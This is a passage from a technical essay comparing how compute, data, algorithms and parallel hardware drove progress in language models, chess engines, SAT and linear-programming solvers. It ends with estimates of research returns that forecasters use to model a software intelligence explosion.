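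Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to doubt that data explains everything. The finding is evidence against distillation and synthetic text as the main causes, but not against better filtering of web pages, because the studies didn't exclude models that benefited from it. They may also have included some distilled models or models trained on synthetic data, since developers don't always disclose how they made their training data.

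Other evidence from Epoch AI supports Millidge's view. Models improved over the year to early 2026 even though training compute didn't grow much. Better data can explain this more easily than methods that help only at larger scale. In a study of 231 models, Ho and colleagues also attributed most of the efficiency gain to needing less data rather than fewer parameters, although small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse this result.

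Overall, the evidence supports Millidge's view for small models and tests of specific skills, but it is much weaker for text prediction at large scale, where Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of the gain, measured on a log scale, to scale-dependent methods.

### Does data supply predict the shares?

If scarce data were the main reason that algorithms account for a large share of progress in some fields, their share should be small in fields that have plenty of data or need none.

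| Comparison | Data supply | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | Fixed | 71% |
| Image classification, AlexNet to BiT-L | Much larger for the newer system | 41% |
| Protein structure, 2014 methods to AlphaFold 2 | Structures grew slowly | 35–100%, depending on the calculation |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Plentiful web text | 41% |
| Go self-play, ELF to KataGo | Unlimited, but each game costs compute | Over 100%, because compute fell |
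| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | None needed | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | None needed | 57% |
| SAT solvers, 1999–2019 | None needed | 50% |

The two image-classification rows fit the prediction, but compute also grew much more between AlexNet and BiT-L, which by itself lowers the algorithmic share. Go, mixed-integer programming and SAT do not fit, because their algorithmic shares are higher than that of language models even though they have no fixed limit on data. Linear programming needs no training data, yet its algorithmic share is about the same as that of language models, which need enormous amounts.

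Data supply is better at explaining why progress stalls than why the shares of compute and algorithms differ. A shortage of data is the most likely reason that networks like AlphaFold's have done so much less for RNA than for proteins, which leaves little progress on RNA to divide between compute and algorithms.

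## Do problems solved by search differ from problems solved by learning?

Problems solved by search differ from those solved by learning mainly in when compute is used. Search programs use most of it at run time, while learning programs use much of it during training. Many studies count only run-time compute or only training compute, which can change the share of progress attributed to algorithms by tens of percentage points. There is little evidence that compute accounts for more of the progress in search-heavy fields.

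### How fast a search tree grows

A chess program looks ahead by considering each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. If there are b choices at every turn and the program looks d moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, it has to judge b^d final positions. Thompson and colleagues give the example of ten choices per turn, which lead to 10,000 positions after four moves and 1,000,000 after six. Real chess positions have about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead leads to 35^6 positions, or about 1.8 billion.

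Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision while evaluating far fewer positions. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw. It then examines a second move and finds that the opponent has a winning reply. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the opponent's other replies. It skips the most when it examines the strongest moves first. The number of positions then falls to about b^(d/2), which for six levels of chess is 35^3, or about 43,000, ignoring a small constant factor.

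With ideal pruning, each extra level multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about 6, instead of 35. Programmers call this multiplier the effective branching factor. It agrees with the old chess machine Belle, which needed roughly six times the speed for each extra level. If B is the effective branching factor and the program can examine N positions, then

depth = log(N) / log(B)

Search depth therefore grows only logarithmically with compute. When B is 6, ten times the compute adds 1.3 levels. At Belle's 200 Elo points per level, that is about 257 points, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found across different programs. Go has around 250 legal moves per turn, so even with ideal pruning, ten times the compute would add only 0.8 levels.

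### Better pruning is worth more on faster computers

Better pruning lowers B, which makes the line of performance against compute steeper, whereas in the simple model better algorithms only raise the line. To reach depth d, the old program must search (B_old / B_new)^d times as many positions as the new one.

In a 2008 forum discussion quoted by michiguel in *Hardware vs Software*, one participant put the effective branching factor of chess programs at 40 without pruning, 6 with alpha-beta, 4 in the early 1990s and 2 by 2008. The table shows the effect of a drop from 4 to 2.

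| Positions each program examines | Depth, factor 4 | Depth, factor 2 | Gain at the old program's depth | Gain at the new program's depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1 million | 10 | 20 | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold |
| 1 billion | 15 | 30 | 32,000-fold | 1 billion-fold |

Suppose a field moves from the old program, examining 1,000 positions and reaching a depth of 5 levels, to the new one, examining a million and reaching 20. The algorithmic share is 33% if the target is 5 levels and 67% if it is 20. Applying Shapley values to depth gives 50%.

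Uri Blass objected in the same discussion that programs which prune more play worse at any given depth, so the million-fold figure overstates the improvement in playing strength.

The participants also disagreed about whether newer pruning methods need fast computers. One of these methods, the null move, gives the opponent a free turn and stops searching if the position still looks good. Another searches less promising moves less deeply. Don thought both needed some depth before they helped, so a programmer who travelled back in time with modern knowledge could write only a slightly better program. Blass replied that they worked at every time limit. He cited two matches in which Rybka 3, on a single 1.2 GHz processor, scored about 50% against rivals running on four 2.4 GHz cores. Rybka's advantage therefore survived on a slower machine, but 1.2 GHz was still fast by the standards of the early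 1990s. When Don asked whether hardware or software deserved the credit, michiguel answered "neither" and called it a "synergistic effect". The arithmetic supports this answer, since much of the gain from better pruning appears only when there is enough compute to search deeply.

### Removing branches in SAT and integer programming

The same arithmetic applies to solvers. A logical formula with 50 variables has 2^50 possible combinations of true and false, or about 10^15. If a SAT solver finds that particular values of three variables can't occur together, the clause it learns rules out an eighth of the combinations at once, about 1.4 × 10^14.

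In integer programming, a cutting plane can let a solver show earlier that nothing in a branch will beat the best plan found so far. If a search tree splits in two at each of 30 levels, abandoning one branch at level 10 removes about a million final branches. Real trees are much less regular, but the gain still depends on depth. An improvement that reduces growth from 2-fold to 1.5-fold per level cuts the number of final branches by a factor of about 5,600 over 30 levels and 31 million over 60. This helps explain why measured solver speedups are largest on the hardest problems.

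Without such an improvement, a computer 12 times faster can search only 3.6 levels deeper in a tree that doubles at each level. This is a likely reason the old integer-programming solvers usually finished quickly or not at all. A chess program can stop at any depth and play the best move found so far, so a shallower search only lowers its rating somewhat, but a solver that has to prove its plan is the best must search or rule out every branch. The same kind of improvement can thus look like a modest rating gain in chess and an infinite speedup in planning.

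### Stockfish's neural network

Learning lets a program do some of this work in advance. Until August 2020, Stockfish judged the positions at the end of its search with formulas that experts had written by hand. Its developers then added a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from moderate-depth searches. The network can then estimate in one step what would otherwise take a short search. It runs well on ordinary processors because most moves change only part of the calculation.

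With equal thinking time, the network added 93 Elo points on one processor thread and 89 on eight. That is more than a typical year's progress, which the Stockfish project put at about 80 points when it released version 14. Whether the gain came from compute or algorithms depends on what counts as compute.

| Measure of compute | Change when the network arrived | Apparent source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
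| Positions examined per second | Fell by about half | Algorithms, which also made up for the lost speed |
| Thinking time on the same computer | None | Algorithms |
| Run-time and training compute together | Rose | Algorithms and compute |

The first row uses Thompson and colleagues' unit for chess. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version of Stockfish examined more than 50 million positions per second, about half its earlier speed. If doubling the speed adds 60 Elo points, a 90-point gain is equivalent to 2.8 times the thinking time, but 5.7 times the number of positions, because the new version examines about half as many per second.

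The compute used to train Stockfish 14 is easy to overlook because training a network took only a couple of hours once developers had the data. That data consisted of billions of positions evaluated by Stockfish and billions more evaluated by Leela, a neural engine that had needed its own training.

Suppose that evaluating each of a billion positions required searching 10,000 others. At 50 million positions per second, that would take about 56 hours. This would be an enormous amount of computing time for a single game, but spread over a million games it comes to 0.2 seconds each. Hand-written formulas also took computing time before any game was played, because developers tuned them by having versions of Stockfish play each other many thousands of times.

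In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed leaving learned knowledge out of the test if producing it took more compute than the old engine's developers could have afforded. He warned that including it could make the test greatly overstate what human research had achieved.

### Trading training for search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training and run-time compute substitute for each other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's self-play method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play each other. The best snapshots also played MoHex,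 a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, to anchor the ratings.

With the search fixed at 64 positions per move, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the run-time compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

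Jones had expected run-time compute to be much more effective than training compute. A search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. But the developer has to train the network only once, however many games it plays.

Counting only one kind of compute can lead researchers to credit algorithms with progress that came from compute. Suppose a team increases both training and run-time compute 100-fold and changes nothing else, so the true algorithmic share is zero. At Jones's exchange rate, the extra training is equivalent to a 225-fold increase in run-time compute (15 × 15), so the total improvement is equivalent to a 22,500-fold increase. A researcher who counted only run-time compute would attribute the unexplained 225-fold to algorithms, an algorithmic share of 54%. One who counted only training compute would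 get 46%.

These figures come from small networks playing one simple game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports Jones's finding on training, but not the rate at which training compute can replace search compute.

### Trading training for thinking in language models

Language models can use extra run-time compute to reason for longer or to attempt a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

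1 − (1 − p)^k

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combined this formula with a scaling law for training. By their accounting, one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters uses as much compute as ten attempts by a model with 7 billion. If the large model solved 30% of problems and the small one had a 5% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would give the small model a 40% chance of producing at least one correct answer, though this helps only if someone can recognise it.

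The equations were fitted to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters. For users who make many attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training such a model takes more compute than is needed to reach the same loss. A study that tracked only training compute would therefore make the developer's methods look inefficient, even though the model saves compute at run time.

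Estimates of the exchange rate for language models vary widely.

| Setting | Increase in training compute | Equivalent increase at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Hex on a 9×9 board (Jones) | 10-fold | 15-fold |
| Rule of thumb for several techniques (Epoch AI) | About 10-fold | Somewhat more than 10-fold |
| Science questions (Ruiloba Portilla) | 10-fold | 14- or 25-fold |
| Reasoning models (Ord) | 10-fold, reinforcement learning only | 3-fold |

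The rule of thumb comes from a 2023 analysis that Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, puts the exchange rate between training and inference compute at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. But the underlying figures are 1.6 million tokens for the models with less training and 111,300 for those with more, a 14-fold difference. They also count tokens instead of operations. If models with ten times the training compute had three times as many parameters, the smaller models would use a third as many operations per token, and the difference in operations would be less than fivefold.

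The lowest estimate comes from Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* On OpenAI's published charts, 100 times more run-time compute raised scores on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute for the same gain. For ordinary training, Ord cites Jones's work and suggests that 100 times more training replaces 1,000 times more search, but Jones's work puts the figure at 225.

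Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold figure because the charts have few data points and the slope can vary greatly between reinforcement learning methods. The 3-fold rate also covers only the reinforcement learning stage of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a model's total training compute by only 9%, because that stage used so little compute to begin with. Training therefore looks like an inefficient way to save compute at run time if a study counts only reinforcement learning, but an extremely efficient one if it counts all training.

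Reasoning models raise the same accounting problem as Stockfish's network, except that the uncounted compute is used at run time. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* could separate the causes of their roughly tenfold gain in only one case. There, about half the gain on a log scale came from longer thinking, which produced 10 to 20 times more text, so removing that half would leave a gain of about threefold. Ord attributes even more of the gain to longer thinking, though both analyses rely on the same pair of Claude models. The split is also partly arbitrary, because longer thinking became so useful only after the model was trained to reason.

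### Do search-heavy fields owe more to compute?

When all the extra training compute is counted, algorithms account for 20% of progress in image classification and 42% in language models. They account for about 50% in SAT solving, 57% in mixed-integer programming and 31 to 70% in chess. In most of the solver and chess comparisons, programs had the same time on one computer, so nearly all of their extra compute came from faster hardware. On this basis, compute has mattered at least as much in the learning fields as in the search fields.

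Search-heavy fields look more dependent on compute only if the comparison ignores the money that developers of learned systems spent on more chips.

Thompson and colleagues' 88% for chess isn't a share of progress, so it doesn't show that search is unusually dependent on compute. Uncounted training compute can't explain the figure, since few of their chess engines needed much of it. Their measure for Go also appears to leave out training compute, and including it would attribute more of the improvement to compute.

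## Does it matter how well the work suits parallel chips?

It matters a great deal, because since the mid-2000s most hardware progress has come from chips that do more operations at once rather than finish each one sooner. Before then, almost any program ran much faster on a new computer. Once heat kept manufacturers from raising clock speeds much further, they put more processor cores on each chip. Graphics chips, or GPUs, took this approach furthest, with thousands of simple cores.

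Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, compare a server processor running 16 threads with Nvidia's H100 GPU. The GPU's peak speed is 26 trillion high-precision operations a second, about 100 times the processor's, and it can move data to and from memory about 15 times as fast. A program whose steps must run one after another can use almost none of this extra capacity. That is one reason two decades of new hardware made the old, mostly single-core planning software in Koch and colleagues' tests only 20 times as fast.

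### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the most that extra processors can achieve when part of a job has to happen in order:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Here s is the sequential fraction of the job and N is the number of processors. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor and 10% of it is sequential. With 10 processors, the sequential part still takes 10 minutes and the rest takes 9, for a speed-up of 5.3. With 100 processors the speed-up is 9.2, and with 1,000 it is 9.9. The job always takes at least 10 minutes, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

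The formula applies to a job of fixed size. People with bigger machines often take on bigger jobs, which may have a smaller sequential fraction. A larger neural network, for example, has more arithmetic to divide among chips at each step, so its developer can keep more of them busy.

### Reading text in order or all at once

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM process text one token at a time, and each step depends on the result of the one before. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in order, however many chips are available, although developers can process many passages at once.

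During training, a transformer can predict all the tokens in a passage at the same time, each from the ones before it, because the whole passage is already known. It loses this advantage when it writes new text, because each new token depends on the last.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency gap between LSTMs and transformers as a ratio of operations, so it doesn't include the advantage of parallel training. The gap would probably be larger if measured in days of training. Parallel training may also have widened the gap in operations by making it practical to train transformers at the scales where they save the most operations.

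### Search on many processors

Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors because it uses earlier results to decide what to skip. If one processor searches the most promising move while another starts on the next, the second doesn't yet have the score its move must beat, so it searches replies that a single processor would have skipped.

Modern chess engines lose less to this problem than one might expect. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that eight threads gained 179 Elo points over one thread in games with about a minute per player. One thread given eight times as long gained 218. The wiki's efficiency figure of 82% is the ratio of these two Elo gains. If every doubling of time adds the same number of points, the eight threads were worth about 5.5 times the thinking time, or 69% of the ideal eightfold gain.

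With 64 threads and very short games, Stockfish had to examine about twice as many positions as a single thread to play equally well. The waste shrinks in longer games. The wiki's contributors estimate an efficiency of 80% or more for over 300 threads at the time limits of major engine tournaments, though they call this extrapolation a leap of faith. A test in the forum discussion *Stockfish and serious hardware* gives some support, since 384 threads beat 64 by 94 points. One participant was surprised, because an earlier version had gained only 6 points when going from 16 to 32 cores.

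All these tests used ordinary processor cores, which suit the way Stockfish's neural network evaluates positions one after another. When developers stopped the network from reusing calculations from one position to the next, the engine searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo points.

SAT solving is much harder to divide among processors. A parallel system typically runs many differently configured solvers on the same formula and lets them exchange the clauses they learn. According to Schreiber and Sanders (2024), the previous leading system, HordeSat, achieved a median speed-up of 13 on 2,048 cores, an efficiency of 0.6%. A job that was 7.6% sequential would have the same speed-up under Amdahl's law. A few formulas had far higher speed-ups, some greater than the number of cores, probably because one of the solvers happened to search in the right place.

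The solvers also need to share clauses with each other. *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (2022) found that performance suffered badly when its solvers could share only a few. The need for proofs may also limit how much parallel chips can help. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) describes research on formulas with no solution, for which a solver has to produce a proof. These proofs tend to be very deep, with bottlenecks that a solver must work through in order. It is unclear whether the same limit applies to formulas that do have a solution. Neither problem arises for someone with 2,048 separate formulas, because each formula can have its own core.

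### Linear programming moves to GPUs

The simplex method is sequential, since each move from corner to corner depends on the last. Barrier methods take fewer, larger steps, but each step requires solving a system of equations. GPUs speed up these solves unevenly, and the solves can take 10 to 100 times as much memory as the problem.

First-order methods avoid these large systems of equations. Most of the new GPU solvers use one that keeps a trial plan and a price for breaking each constraint, and repeats two steps:

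1. Adjust the plan to reduce its cost at the current prices, keeping every quantity within its allowed range.
2. Raise the prices of constraints that the plan breaks, and lower the prices of those with room to spare.

The second step uses a point slightly beyond the new plan, because otherwise the method can spiral away from the answer. Nearly all the work is multiplying a large table of coefficients by a list of numbers, and a GPU can process many rows of the table at once.

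The basic method is too weak for general use. It solved only 113 of 383 test problems to moderate accuracy within 100,000 rounds. Researchers added improvements such as rescaling the problem and restarting from better points, which raised the total to 371. The resulting solver, PDLP, first ran on ordinary processors in 2021, and a GPU version called cuPDLP followed in 2023. Lu and Yang give these average times at moderate accuracy:

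| Solver | Hardware | All 383 problems | 20 largest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, barrier method | Processor, 16 threads | 14.9 seconds | 416 seconds |
| PDLP | Processor, 4 threads | 34.6 seconds | 736 seconds |
| cuPDLP | One H100 GPU | 12.0 seconds | 111 seconds |

On an ordinary processor, PDLP was slower than the commercial solver Gurobi, but its GPU version was faster than Gurobi. More threads didn't always help. PDLP averaged 44 seconds with one thread and 127 with 16. Gurobi's barrier method was still faster when Gurobi had simplified the problems first, or when the answers had to be very accurate.

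Better algorithms have since narrowed that gap. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025), in *cuPDLPx*, report that their solver ran 2.5 to 6.8 times faster than cuPDLP on the same type of GPU. Among other changes, they replaced a sequential search for the right step size with a fixed one. Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, tested newer solvers on 49 public benchmark problems, using one H100 or 16 processor cores. For the GPU solvers, these results are for high accuracy:

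| Solver | Hardware | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, dual simplex | Processor | 42 | 485 seconds |
| Gurobi, barrier method | Processor | 45 | 50 seconds |
| H-PDLP | GPU | 47 | 22 seconds |
| cuPDLPx | GPU | 48 | 20 seconds |

The comparison probably favors the GPU solvers. Lu and Tang gave every solver the same simplified problems and switched off the solvers' own simplification steps, which are a strength of commercial software. The solvers also used different rules for deciding when an answer was accurate enough. *D-PDLP* (2026) found that even at moderate accuracy, the commercial solver COPT solved 50 problems on a similar benchmark, while the best GPU solvers solved 46 and took at least 1.8 times as long on average.

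GPUs help most with very large problems. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a problem with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight GPUs. In an earlier study, the solver PDLP had needed 21 hours on a 32-core processor. But on a shipping problem, four GPUs took longer than one (113 seconds versus 107 for the same number of iterations) because they had to exchange so much data.

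Integer programming could benefit too, since its solvers generate many related linear programs that a GPU can process together. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) reports that a GPU solver ran between 0.6 and 1,250 times as fast as a simplex solver on 28 cores, depending on the problem.

### Operations or time?

A method that suits GPUs can be less efficient than its predecessor when measured in FLOP but still run faster. For example, if it needs five times as many operations but the GPU performs them 50 times faster, it runs ten times faster overall.

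The 20 largest problems in Lu and Yang's comparison show how much this can change the algorithmic share. Switching from Gurobi's barrier method on a CPU to cuPDLP on a GPU made solving them 3.7 times faster. The shares below compare logarithms of the speed-ups and assume that the barrier method would have gained nothing from the GPU. That is roughly right, since Lu and Yang describe such gains as modest.

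| What changes first | Share for the method | Share for the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The method | −43% | 143% |
| The hardware | 100% | 0% |
| Average of both orders | 28% | 72% |

The new method performed worse than the old one on the old hardware, but the old method could not benefit from the new hardware. Even the average is debatable because it counts the changes that adapted PDLP to GPUs as hardware progress.

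If compute is measured by available operations, the algorithm appears to have become 27 times less efficient, because peak speed rose about 100-fold while solving became only 3.7 times faster. But these solvers spend much of their time moving data, and the GPU's memory was only about 15 times faster.

FLOP is a reasonable unit for comparing language models trained on similar chips, though it misses gains from keeping those chips busier. Time and cost include those gains but mix them with gains from better hardware, as in the 2026 factoring records. Some gains in a timed contest don't come from suiting the hardware better. When Gundlach used Claude to sort the improvements in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, changes to the network's design seemed to matter most.

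### Does hardware choose the winning ideas?

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can then look like failures, and progress can stall. A post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers and researchers, argues that this hardware lottery continues today because modern chips are exceptionally good at the matrix multiplication that neural networks need.

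Linear programming partly fits Hooker's account. Researchers tried first-order methods in the 1950s, but solver developers spent decades working with processors best suited to sequential code. But suitable chips weren't enough. AlexNet ran on graphics cards in 2012, 11 years before cuPDLP, and the basic first-order method would have failed on most problems without the later improvements.

One objection to Hooker's argument is that successful algorithms also shape hardware. Chipmakers added special circuits for matrix multiplication because neural networks had already proved useful. It is also hard to define a "better" algorithm without reference to hardware. A developer with a fixed budget has good reason to prefer the design that makes the best use of available chips.

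The transformer doesn't clearly support either side. It needs fewer operations than the LSTM, so it didn't succeed only because it runs faster on GPUs. But LSTMs might have attracted more research, and improved further, if they had suited GPUs equally well.

### Can research itself run in parallel?

The search for better algorithms also has sequential parts. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls what makes this possible "parallelization technology", which includes simulators that allow parallel testing and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer,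 research effort or parallelization technology.

AI research has two such bottlenecks. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to coordinate so that they learn from each other's results and don't duplicate work. AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code, logs and context directly, but Trammell expects some limit to remain.

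This limit probably explains little about past differences between fields, since Trammell thinks a shortage of research effort was usually the bigger problem. It could matter much more if AI multiplies the number of researchers. If parallelization technology kept pace with them, progress would accelerate as standard models predict. If it improved more slowly, the acceleration would be weaker or might not continue. Nobody has measured which is more likely. Trammell suggests testing this by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

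### Did hardware fit decide which fields got more compute?

How well a field's work suited parallel chips limited how much compute it could use, but demand and money determined how much it received. Extra spending mostly buys more chips, not faster ones, so it speeds up a single job only if the work can be divided among them. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, so on a logarithmic scale about four-fifths of the growth in language models' training compute had to come from larger budgets. Neural networks could use thousands of extra chips, whereas a solver like HordeSat would have gained little from them on a single formula.

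Work that suits parallel chips doesn't always attract more compute. The chess engine Stockfish can use hundreds of cores fairly well, but compute for chess engines has grown slowly, probably because few people will pay for more strength than a desktop computer provides. Many users of linear programming also have little need for more compute. Gurobi solved about 35% of the 383 test problems within a second.

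Some of the difference in compute growth also comes from how researchers measured it, because the main studies of planning problems and SAT left out both GPUs and larger budgets.

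## Which field's history should guide forecasts for frontier AI models?

The recent history of language models is the best guide for forecasting frontier models, even though it is short and poorly measured. No other field has combined such fast growth in compute and research effort with such a broad range of tasks. Image classification comes closest. Chess engines and solvers differ from frontier models in almost every way that matters for a forecast.

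Forecasters usually borrow from another field an estimate of how well research effort turns into better algorithms. The share of that field's progress that came from algorithms is of little use to them, because it depends on how fast compute happened to grow there.

### The return to research

The return to research is

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Both rates are logarithmic, so r is 1 if doubling research effort makes algorithms twice as efficient, and 2 if it makes them four times as efficient. In the long run, r equals λ / β, where λ is the payoff from extra effort and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

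While people do the research, progress continues at any positive r as long as research effort keeps growing. If AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so progress itself increases research effort. The table assumes that each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, that λ is 1, and that nothing else limits them.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
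|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps rising. If r is above 1, progress speeds up without new chips or staff, which people call a software intelligence explosion. With an r of 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so in practice some limit on algorithms or experiments would have to end the acceleration.

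### Estimates from other fields

*Estimating Idea Production* estimates r for several kinds of software and for the productivity of the whole US economy. In the table, the ranges for Stockfish and the US economy are calculated from standard errors. The growth in effort for the middle four rows is worked back from the study's simpler estimates.

| Field | Efficiency growth per year | Effort growth per year | r | 90% range |
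|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 55% | 23% | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision | 152% | 89% | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 113% | 58% | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 41% | 9% | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 12% | 8% | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| US economy | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 |

A high r doesn't require fast progress. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving, but SAT solving has the higher r because the number of people working on it grew slowly.

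Each of the middle four estimates combines a single average rate of progress with very loose starting assumptions, under which r could have been anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5. The measure of effort is the number of people who published papers on each subject, which leaves out the compute used for experiments. For SAT, the rate of progress is itself inferred from the finding that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, together with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

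The chess data are far better, with hundreds of ratings and a daily count of the test runs that Stockfish's developers completed. But simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort overstates r, giving 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. This shortcut is reliable when both have grown steadily for a long time, which wasn't true of Stockfish.

How a study defines research effort matters as much as its statistics. A study of chess could count people working on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster, which lowers the estimate of r. For the US economy, the researchers couldn't rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

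### How forecasters have used these estimates

Epoch AI, where the researchers worked, announced the results in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The results soon became a standard input to forecasts. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback from AI doing research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates.

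Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), simulates how investment in AI affects automation and growth. It uses an r of about 1.25, based on several software fields including computer vision and chess. Its λ of 0.4 comes from Stockfish, which had the best data available. Together, these values give a β of 0.32.

They then reduced λ to 0.14, because doubling a research budget less than doubles the amount of research labour. This makes the return to spending 0.14 / 0.32, or about 0.44. In the long run, doubling the budget would make algorithms only 1.4 times as efficient, while doubling the number of researchers would make them 2.4 times as efficient, a return above 1. It is unclear which return applies to AI systems that do research, because a company can copy a trained model far more easily than it can hire people, but still has to pay for the chips that run the copies and their experiments.

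*GATE* also caps future gains from algorithms, at 10,000-fold by default. The paper describes this limit as highly speculative and allows values from 50-fold to 100 million-fold. It acknowledges that the model treats algorithmic progress as a single number and ignores how gains vary with scale.

### Is chess relevant to frontier AI?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano argues for learning from many fields. Christiano wants to predict how much AI will improve when research effort grows enormously. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, that would be evidence that neural networks behave similarly. If such returns were rare, Christiano would trust them less, even after seeing them in neural networks for a while.

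The commenter who called chess atypical because of its long record also asked for a reason to compare it with frontier AI. On this view, a forecaster has to explain why frontier AI resembles a particular field, or why it belongs at a particular point between fields driven almost entirely by software and fields driven almost entirely by hardware. Sharing the label "AI" doesn't make two fields similar, since the label partly reflects which university department studies a problem. If ease of measurement is the only reason to study chess, the results may be useless.

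Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through many small tricks, and that AI capable of helping with research is more like chess, SAT, factoring or image classification than multiplication. Someone who knows the facts about many fields should also forecast better than someone who dismisses each one as different.

Both have a point, but the estimates so far don't pass Christiano's own test. The ranges for chess and SAT don't overlap, though some of that gap may come from counting test runs in one field and authors in the other. Pooling the fields shows only that r is probably within a factor of a few of 1, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

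### How similar are the candidates?

The table compares frontier language models with the fields that forecasters might use.

| Field | Compute growth per year | Training data | Larger gains at larger scale? | Growth in research effort per year | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models | About 4-fold | Web text and data made with compute | Probably | About 3-fold | Very broad |
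| Image classification | Fast, with rising budgets | Fixed at first, then much larger | For some designs | 1.9-fold | One task |
| Protein structure | Very fast, but based on five systems | Few measured structures | Likely, but untested | No figure | One task |
| Go | About 2-fold | Self-play | For some methods | No figure | One game |
| Chess | 1.3- to 1.6-fold | Little until 2020 | Partly | 1.2-fold | One game |
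| SAT and planning solvers | 1.2- to 1.6-fold, hardware only | None needed | Yes, on harder problems | About 1.1-fold | Formal problems |

Image classification is the best match for frontier AI models. Its developers also train neural networks on similar chips, and both its compute and its research community have grown quickly. Its r of 1.44 is therefore more relevant to language models than the figures for chess or SAT. But this estimate comes from a decade of progress on one fixed task, and its range extends below 1.

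Solvers are a poor match despite their clean data. Their research communities grow slowly, and decades of work have gone into well-defined problems with exact answers. One important similarity to language models is that better methods help most on the largest or hardest problems. Compute use is growing fast in protein structure prediction, but the field has advanced in a few large jumps, and nobody has estimated its r.

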